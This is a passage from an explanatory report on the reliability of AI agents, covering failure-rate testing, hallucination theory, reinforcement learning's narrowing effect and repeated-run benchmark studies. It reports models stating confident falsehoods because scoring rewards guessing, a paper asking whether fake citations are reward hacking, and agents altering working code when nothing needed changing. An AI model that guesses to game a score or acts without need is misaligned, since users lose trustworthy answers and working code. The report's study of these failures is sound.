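| 99% | 4 | 1 run in 160 | 6 | 1 run in 590 |
| 99.9% | 7 | 1 run in 1,280 | 61 | 1 run in 61,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 1 run in 10,240 | 608 | 1 run in 6.1 million |

With geometric frequencies, each nine takes another three fixes, as Karpathy's claim implies. With the power law, each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the last. Engineers also have to see a failure before they can fix it, and with each nine, the rarest type they need to find becomes roughly ten times rarer in the geometric version and 100 times rarer under the power law. Karpathy's claim could still hold for calendar time in the geometric version if a company collects experience ten times faster for each nine, for instance by putting more cars on the road. Under the power law, the company would have to collect experience 100 times faster and make fixes ten times faster.

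Records of conventional software offer some support for each pattern. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which engineers removed bugs from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages. A geometric decline fitted all six programs, and the fitted lines imply that each additional nine requires removing between 0.6 and 4.2 bugs. By extending the line far beyond the data, Butler and Finelli calculated that the program above would need 23 bugs removed to reach the aircraft standard, but that finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing.

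Littlewood and Strigini's example looks more like the power law. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew 11.7-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. In the geometric version, both would grow at about the same rate. Under the power law, the average time to the next failure would grow as the square root of total testing time, or 3.4-fold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

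None of this software was trained on examples. Retraining a model can remove many types of failure at once, or bring back old ones, so the number of fixes may be a poor measure of the work. Equal work per nine is a reasonable guess for planning, but there isn't enough evidence to treat it as a law, and the amount of testing certainly grows with each nine.

### Ways to reduce the testing

Simulation lets developers run more trials in less time. Butler and Finelli show that for a system that normally receives one input a day, demonstrating the aircraft standard takes about 1.3 years if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. For a flight computer that already handles ten inputs a second, simulation at that speed saves no time, and the test still takes over a million years.

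Most office agents are closer to the slow system, so their developers can gain a lot. But someone still has to judge the results, and at five minutes per run, a person would need about 2,500 hours to grade 29,956 runs. The larger weakness is realism, because a simulated road or customer contains only the complications its designers included. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as a supplement to road testing, but they don't estimate how many miles it could replace.

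Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then added an extra bus. They generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. Finding this pattern by random sampling would have taken far more questions. But a targeted search doesn't show how often such problems come up in use. If one request in 1,000 is of this kind, the fault adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

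Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing too. A developer whose earlier products proved reliable has some reason to trust the next one, and Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new data, can account for that. The effect is smaller than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced n successful systems out of n. For someone who started out knowing nothing about the method, the chance that the next system also succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that still leaves an 8% chance that the next system falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

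In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's problem to include such evidence. The researcher considers this more realistic because nobody would put a car on the road without first taking many precautions. Strong claims were still hard to prove, and the final confidence depended heavily on how much the developers could justify before the driving began.

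In a structural argument, engineers infer the reliability of a whole system from its parts. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two will be wrong on the same input only about three times in a trillion. That rate is too low to measure by testing, but engineers can calculate it from the programs' individual error rates, which they can test.

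The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Language models that learned from much of the same text could easily share mistakes too.

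A reasonable amount of testing may not expose the problem. Suppose that each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed the programs failed independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

Mathematical proof avoids sampling, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For many tasks people give language models, nobody has written a formal description of a correct result.

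Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence. A plant that needs a lower failure rate has to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a refund agent's payments could go through a separate program that refuses anything above $200. The operator would then need much less evidence about how often the agent tries to pay out $20,000, but would still have to test how often it pays $150 to the wrong person.

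## Why training leaves rare and confident errors

Rare failures are hard to remove in training because few examples contain them, and they are hard to find in testing for much the same reason. The usual scoring methods also cause a problem, because they often favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

### Training optimises an average

Pretraining is a language model's first stage of learning from text. It adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each piece of training text. Reinforcement learning comes later and makes rewarded outputs more likely. When a program marks each attempt at a problem right or wrong, the algorithm maximises the average success rate over the training problems, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (RLVR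 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Both averages count each kind of case in proportion to how often it occurs.

Suppose that 10% of a support agent's training cases are password resets, and the agent handles 98% of them correctly. One case in 10,000 concerns an account whose owner has died, and the agent gets all of these wrong. Raising its success on password resets to 99% adds 0.1 percentage points to its average, while getting every one of the rare cases right adds only 0.01 points. Yet if there are 1,000 equally rare kinds of request, together they make up 10% of the agent's work.

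The logarithmic loss used in pretraining narrows the gap because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of the right text from 0.1% to 90% in the rare case lowers the average loss by about 0.0007, while raising it from 98% to 99% in the common case lowers it by about 0.0010. Neither average reflects how much damage a failure does, unless developers weight errors by their harm.

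This argument explains why training tends to remove rare errors last, but it doesn't prove that they must remain. A large enough model with enough examples could get both cases right, which would raise its average further. Developers can also add examples of a rare case once they know about it.

### Rules that an ordinary test cannot tell apart

Developers often can't tell from a good test score which rule a model has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. One training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training) but behave differently elsewhere. The models may differ only in something as minor as their random starting weights. A developer therefore can't use the test score to tell which of them will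 work best in other conditions.

Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass. A model that detects cows and a model that detects grass will get the same score on that set, and on any larger set where the cows all stand on grass. Their scores will differ only when someone adds a photograph such as a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gave the name shortcut learning to the use of rules like the grass rule, which work on a standard benchmark and fail in harder conditions. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites earlier work in which image recognition networks classified the same object differently when its surroundings changed.

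Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training or testing and those in use, exposes such weaknesses. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Some clinics couldn't fully darken the room where nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system rejected many of the poor images that resulted. Rejecting an image is safer than misreading it, but it makes more work for the nurse and can require the patient to make another trip.

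The system could still be accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease among 7,651 Thai patients, with retina specialists checking every image. That figure doesn't cover much of what the nurses dealt with. In the same study, 31.5% of patients were referred, for reasons that included disease and ungradable images.

These ideas date from when developers usually trained a model for one task on one labelled dataset. Large pretrained models learn from far more varied material, so they encounter fewer unfamiliar inputs, and later models have lost some of the old weaknesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

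Models still learn some behaviours narrowly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, to decline questions when its chance of being right fell below a stated threshold. The model stopped declining when Moon added one line to the prompt.

### Why a well-trained model states falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model generates. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations by comparing the task of producing a valid statement with that of recognising one.

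The recognition test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible errors, it marks a statement valid when it gives the statement a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when recognising) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid replies. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E and the corresponding share of training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

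If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that has learned only that birthdays are dates gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, set by the 364 wrong dates, so the model marks every date invalid, including the right one, and gets half of the recognition test wrong. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. If the model always names a date, its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

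Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, which makes the bound much weaker for small training sets. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million training examples but less than 8% for one million.

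The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one standard wording, and that no pattern links one answer to another. Real text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the model's error rate. The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, so the researchers reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in finished products.

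Some hallucinations need another explanation. Models have often invented references, even though publications usually appear in many places, such as web pages and other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should be one-off facts. One suggested explanation is that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

Another objection concerns what counts as true. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, two of the same researchers, defines a fact as something the source of the documents could produce, so a true statement that the source could not produce counts as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this by letting the analyst choose which statements are errors, provided none of them occur in the training text.

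### The reward for guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models works against this effort. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, which is never lower than the score for abstaining.

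If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 points makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
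| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One study examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four others, including GSM8K, for the same reason.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −5 points per 100 questions against −56 for o4-mini.

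Arithmetic shows that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but it is a conjecture that such scores are a main reason hallucinations persist. The conjecture depends on how far companies let benchmark results decide what to build and release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them empirically.

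The Nature paper tests part of the argument by having four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, which would lower the model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the prompt stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the same precaution improved the results of all four models at every error penalty tested. The models weren't retrained, so the experiment doesn't show that developers who adopted the new scoring would produce more reliable models.

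Stating the penalty didn't make the models follow it well either. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the precaution they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better never answering. Moon tested 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and found that they barely responded to the stated confidence requirement. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

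A training experiment provides the most direct evidence that rewards train models to guess. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusals to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

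### What reinforcement learning sharpens

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. In a common set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the algorithm makes the attempts that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. If the success rate is 30%, the eight attempts will usually include both passes and failures. If it is 0.1%, all eight fail 99% of the time, leaving no success to reinforce. The method is therefore good at making occasional successes regular, but poor at finding solutions that the model almost never produces.

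Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that reinforcement learning does only the first of these. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Training raised pass@1, but the base models caught up with and overtook the trained ones when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

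One reply is that a base model given many attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted only answers whose reasoning another model judged correct. By that measure, the trained model kept its lead on some benchmarks but showed no improvement on Minerva. Luck can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning on a sample of hard GSM8K problems themselves. Of the 25 problems the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution.

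Chen and colleagues blame the training schedule. Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still narrows the variety of solutions. They tested a 7-billion-weight model on two hard benchmarks. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

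Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), one model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. But in *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to write formal specifications of programs solved more problems after reinforcement learning than before it at every number of attempts. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of problems, up from 85.7%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that starting reinforcement learning before the model had trained on worked solutions raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Narrowing is common, but it depends on how developers train the model.

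Narrowing can be a worthwhile trade-off for someone who needs a dependable agent. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), running each model 128 times on every task in three agent benchmarks. On a simulated shopping benchmark, the base version of Gemma-4 31B had mixed results on 87.6% of tasks and succeeded every time on none. After post-training, it succeeded every time on 26% of tasks and failed every time on 44%. Its behaviour had become less like that of agent B above and more like that of agent A. Pass^k improved, but retrying became much less useful. Post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from each part.

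*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such a trade is unavoidable under certain assumptions. Suppose a model has two strategies, one that solves 70% of problems and another that solves the remaining 30%, and it uses each half the time, so its success rate on every problem is 50%. If training makes the model use the first strategy 90% of the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 66% and pass^5 from 3% to 41%. But the success rate on problems that need the second strategy falls to 10%, and pass@10 over all problems drops from 99.9% to about 90%.

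Liu's theorem covers models in which each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can. In such a model, any gain in pass@1 must reduce success on at least one problem. The conclusion fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether training a real model creates new ones.

The benefit of reinforcement learning is less certain when no program can check the answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of prompts and rewards. Rewards from a checking program soon stopped improving open-ended answers, whatever the prompts. Training on open-ended chat with a reward model (a second model that scores responses) improved open-ended answers and did nearly as well on mathematics and code as training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning can therefore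 help on tasks a program can't check, but the gains depend on a reward model whose scores can be wrong.

Rewarding a model for its final answer can also leave the steps before it unreliable. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models trained this way tended to make more false statements while working towards an answer.

### Whether scale removes these errors

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued that scale and further training had created a new problem. Larger models answered more questions correctly but still failed on some that people find easy, so users had to check even the answers to easy questions. Earlier models had often avoided hard questions, while the newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. The researchers later collected dozens of similar failures from models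 such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked these examples by hand, so the collection doesn't show how often such failures happen.

Models don't necessarily avoid fewer questions as they scale up. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 3% for the older o4-mini. Most of its improvement came from declining questions it would have gotten wrong. When instructed to answer every question, the two models got 21.8% and 20.2% right, and GPT-5-mini got 77% wrong.

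Larger systems answer more factual questions correctly. Without special instructions, the four leading models in the 2026 Nature experiment answered between 37% and 71% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but they answered between 28% and 47% incorrectly. SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, so these aren't error rates for ordinary use.

Some failures can even become more persistent as models get larger. On the shopping benchmark that Oh and colleagues used, the smallest Gemma-4 base model had not overtaken its post-trained version after 128 runs per task. The largest base model overtook its post-trained version after about three runs per task, because post-training had left so many tasks that the model never solved.

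More training text and web search will also remove many errors of knowledge. An agent can look up a birthday that appears in a single obituary, but not one that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues point out that as long as there are questions with no available answer, accuracy scores will keep favouring a guess over "I don't know", however large the model becomes.

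## Experiments that repeat or reword a task

Researchers can measure an agent's reliability directly by giving it the same task several times and counting the successes. They can also change only the form of the task, such as the wording of the request, to see whether success depended on details that shouldn't matter. These experiments avoid most of the selection that makes demonstrations misleading, because the researchers choose the number of runs beforehand and count all of them.

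### Running the same task again

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure how consistently an agent serves different customers who make the same request. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated shop (115 tasks) or airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see and that allow only one correct outcome. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if only the return or the exchange is possible, prefers whichever saves more money. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the correct final state and that the agent told the customer certain facts.

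Each repeat of a task starts from the same database and the same hidden instructions, so only the wording that the two models generate can change. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of runs in the shop, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same 61% of tasks. It evidently handled some requests reliably, while the result on many others depended on how the conversation went.

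Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, since GPT-4's wording of the request could be clear on one run and confusing on the next. An agent can also pass after processing a return without getting the confirmation that the policy requires, as long as the database ends up correct.

GPT-5 showed a similar mixture on the METR tasks described earlier, solving about a third of them in every run and another third in only some runs. METR normally runs each task six times, which is too few to establish that an agent will always succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time.

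In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates ordinary programs and websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a developer who recorded all ten runs would have at least one successful demonstration of each of these tasks.

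In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 long professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. They excluded runs that failed for reasons such as exhausted credit or a crashed test environment. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks still varied between pass, partial credit and fail from run to run.

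This variation also affects comparisons between models. Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 runs on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Single-run scores varied by up to 6 percentage points, depending on which run was chosen for each result. A lead of two or three points on a leaderboard can therefore be luck if each model attempted each task only once.

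### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues measured repeatability and other properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, a long enough period to look for a trend. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a general assistant benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also worked on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an earlier review removed the faulty ones.

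Every agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded each task's instructions, using five paraphrases written by GPT-4o. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example by returning errors or rejecting a login, and separately renamed fields and altered data formats. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task, and a language model checked the records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation.

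The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.9. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is 1 minus the Brier score.

Over the 24 months, this overall score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's customer service tasks follow a set procedure, whereas GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. The researchers note that differences in difficulty or test method could also explain the gap.

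Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents used much the same types of action from run to run but performed them in different orders. Their use of computing also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Many Claude and Gemini models took more actions on harder tasks.

Calibration improved noticeably, and the Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors. On GAIA, a recent model's confidence is therefore a better guide to its average success than an older model's, but no better for deciding which results to check.

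Most of the models handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. This may be because a failed tool call returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while an agent that misunderstands a request gets no such signal. The newest models were generally somewhat less sensitive to wording, but models still differed widely.

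Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

The smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more in which one they use. Another possible explanation is that the formula for outcome consistency gives an agent a perfect score on a task it always fails. A larger model that solves the same task half the time is more useful, but it scores zero for consistency on that task.

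The study has several limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do. The τ-bench set has only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one could produce different results. For instance, a scaffold that automatically repeats failed tool calls could make almost any model look tolerant of faults. The model that judged rule-breaking can also make mistakes.

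The researchers describe their choice and weighting of measures as subjective. Two-thirds of the consistency score comes from the order of actions and the cost of a run, which may not matter to someone who only wants the task done. The predictability score depends partly on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated agent that reports the same confidence on every task scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time. Higher accuracy can therefore raise the reliability score even if the agent gets no better at recognising its mistakes.

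Temperature also complicates the results. The researchers set it to zero where they could, and they warn that this may overestimate the reliability of products that need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy. Reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Comparing them with older models run at zero may understate the newer models' consistency. The reasoning models were still generally more reliable, though their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

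### Why identical requests get different results

Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab traced it in 2025 to the rounding effect described earlier, in which a total depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

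Real computers keep many more digits, so the discrepancies are tiny, but a model does an enormous number of additions for each token. The order of those additions can change with the number of requests a server is handling, and Rabanser and colleagues add that the order of calculations inside a chip may also vary between runs. The output usually stays the same because one token is clearly the most likely. But if "refund" and "exchange" are almost tied, a difference in a late decimal place can change which one the model chooses. An agent then calls a different tool, gets different information back and may never return to the steps it took last time.

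It can be hard to tell whether a repeated test is an exact repeat. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested models on two-option questions about invented words, asking each question three times. At temperature zero, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% of the questions in one experiment, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. But a small model run locally, with decoding the paper describes as deterministic, was unanimous on at most 58% of questions. A deterministic model with identical inputs would have been unanimous on all of them. Something probably differed between the repetitions, so the GPT-4o result can't show how much of the variation came from the servers running it.

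Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested several possible causes by changing them one at a time on OSWorld. For three open models, they set the temperature to zero and used software that calculates the same way at any batch size. With three larger models, they made cosmetic changes to the computer that were irrelevant to the task. They also rewrote the instructions to state more precisely what counted as success. The table gives the success rate for one run (pass^1) and the chance of three successes in three runs (pass^3), before and after each change.

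| Change | Model | pass^1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic model | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| Deterministic model | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| Deterministic model | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% |
| Cosmetic changes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% |
| Cosmetic changes | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% |
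| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

Removing randomness from the model helped two agents and hurt the third, and it left a lot of variation in place. If both the model and the computer had behaved identically every time, the three runs of a task would have had the same result, and pass^3 would have equalled pass^1. For UI-TARS, pass^3 was still 8.5 points lower than pass^1, presumably because the computer behaved differently between runs. For example, a window might open a moment later on one run than on another. Differences of this kind can matter, since the cosmetic changes cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 by 5.5 points. The drop for GPT-5 was smaller and not statistically significant.

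Clearer instructions helped all three models that received them. A request often has more than one sensible reading, but the grading program accepts only one. If a user asks an agent to "save the chart with the report", the agent might paste the chart into the report on one run and save it in the same folder on the next, and only one of these would pass. Some behaviour that looks erratic is therefore due to vague requests. But the experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary user could gain by being clearer, because the researchers consulted the grading program when they rewrote the instructions.

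Agents also varied when the instructions were clear, because they chose different plans. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a plan drawn from its earlier runs on the same task, its pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8%, and to 65.1% after they refined the plan. Giving Claude a plan from its own earlier runs lowered its pass^3 from 67.3% to 63.2%, and refining the plan brought it back up to 66.2%. The researchers knew which earlier runs had succeeded when they made these plans, and an operator often wouldn't.

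*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar effect from vague requests in a smaller experiment. Six models attempted 19 short office tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. Any variation therefore came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 on average and the details that agents entered into the tools scored 0.69. The score for details averaged 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 on the other tasks. The difference between clear and vague requests was larger than the differences between models.

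When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that an operator could catch most divergence by watching only those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. The advice may not hold for agents that take hundreds of actions.

### Agents that repeat the same mistake

An agent can behave consistently across repeated runs of a task and still fail every one. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a bug in a real software project. GPT-5 submitted a patch (a proposed code change) in all 250 of its runs, but only 44% of the patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five patches failed, and these 95 failures made up 68% of its total.

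An operator who monitored only whether the agent finished its work would have seen a perfect record. Comparing the agent's answers with one another wouldn't have helped much either. The five failed patches for a task had an average textual overlap of 0.27, while patches for different tasks overlapped by 0.01. Mehta concludes that the agent misreads the bug the same way each time. The comparison with other tasks exaggerates the similarity, because patches for different tasks change different files and would have little in common anyway. Patches with an overlap of 0.27 could also still differ considerably. A better argument for a fixed misreading is that, for most combinations of model and task, either all five runs succeeded or none did.

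Some of these failures may come from the benchmark rather than the agents. All four models failed eight of the tasks on every run, which Mehta attributes to bug reports whose obvious reading suggests the wrong problem. But OpenAI's audit found that some of this benchmark's tests reject correct programs. If one of the eight tasks had such a test, the agents could have solved it on every run and still been marked as failing.

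Mehta also gave agents the original bug report after fixing the bug. The right response was to change nothing, but each of the four models changed the working code on 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting nothing on 40% of its runs. Because the agents started from the accepted solution, this experiment doesn't depend in the same way on the original tests being fair. It gives clearer evidence that agents tend to act when no action is needed.

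Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted patches on only 70% of its runs in the main experiment but solved 50% of them, more than GPT-5. It seems to have got stuck on the tasks where it never submitted a patch. On all of them it had been repeating the same commands in a loop, and on most it had nearly used up its 250 allowed steps. Mehta may therefore be too generous in crediting it with failing honestly by abstaining. Even so, submitting no patch is better for the user than submitting a wrong one that looks finished.

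### Changing only the form of the request

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) was an early test of how models perform when the details of a problem change. It turned school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates, so that the names and numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. The models of the time scored differently on different versions of the same problem, and they generally did worse when the numbers changed. This suggested that some of their success on the original problems came from familiarity with those problems.

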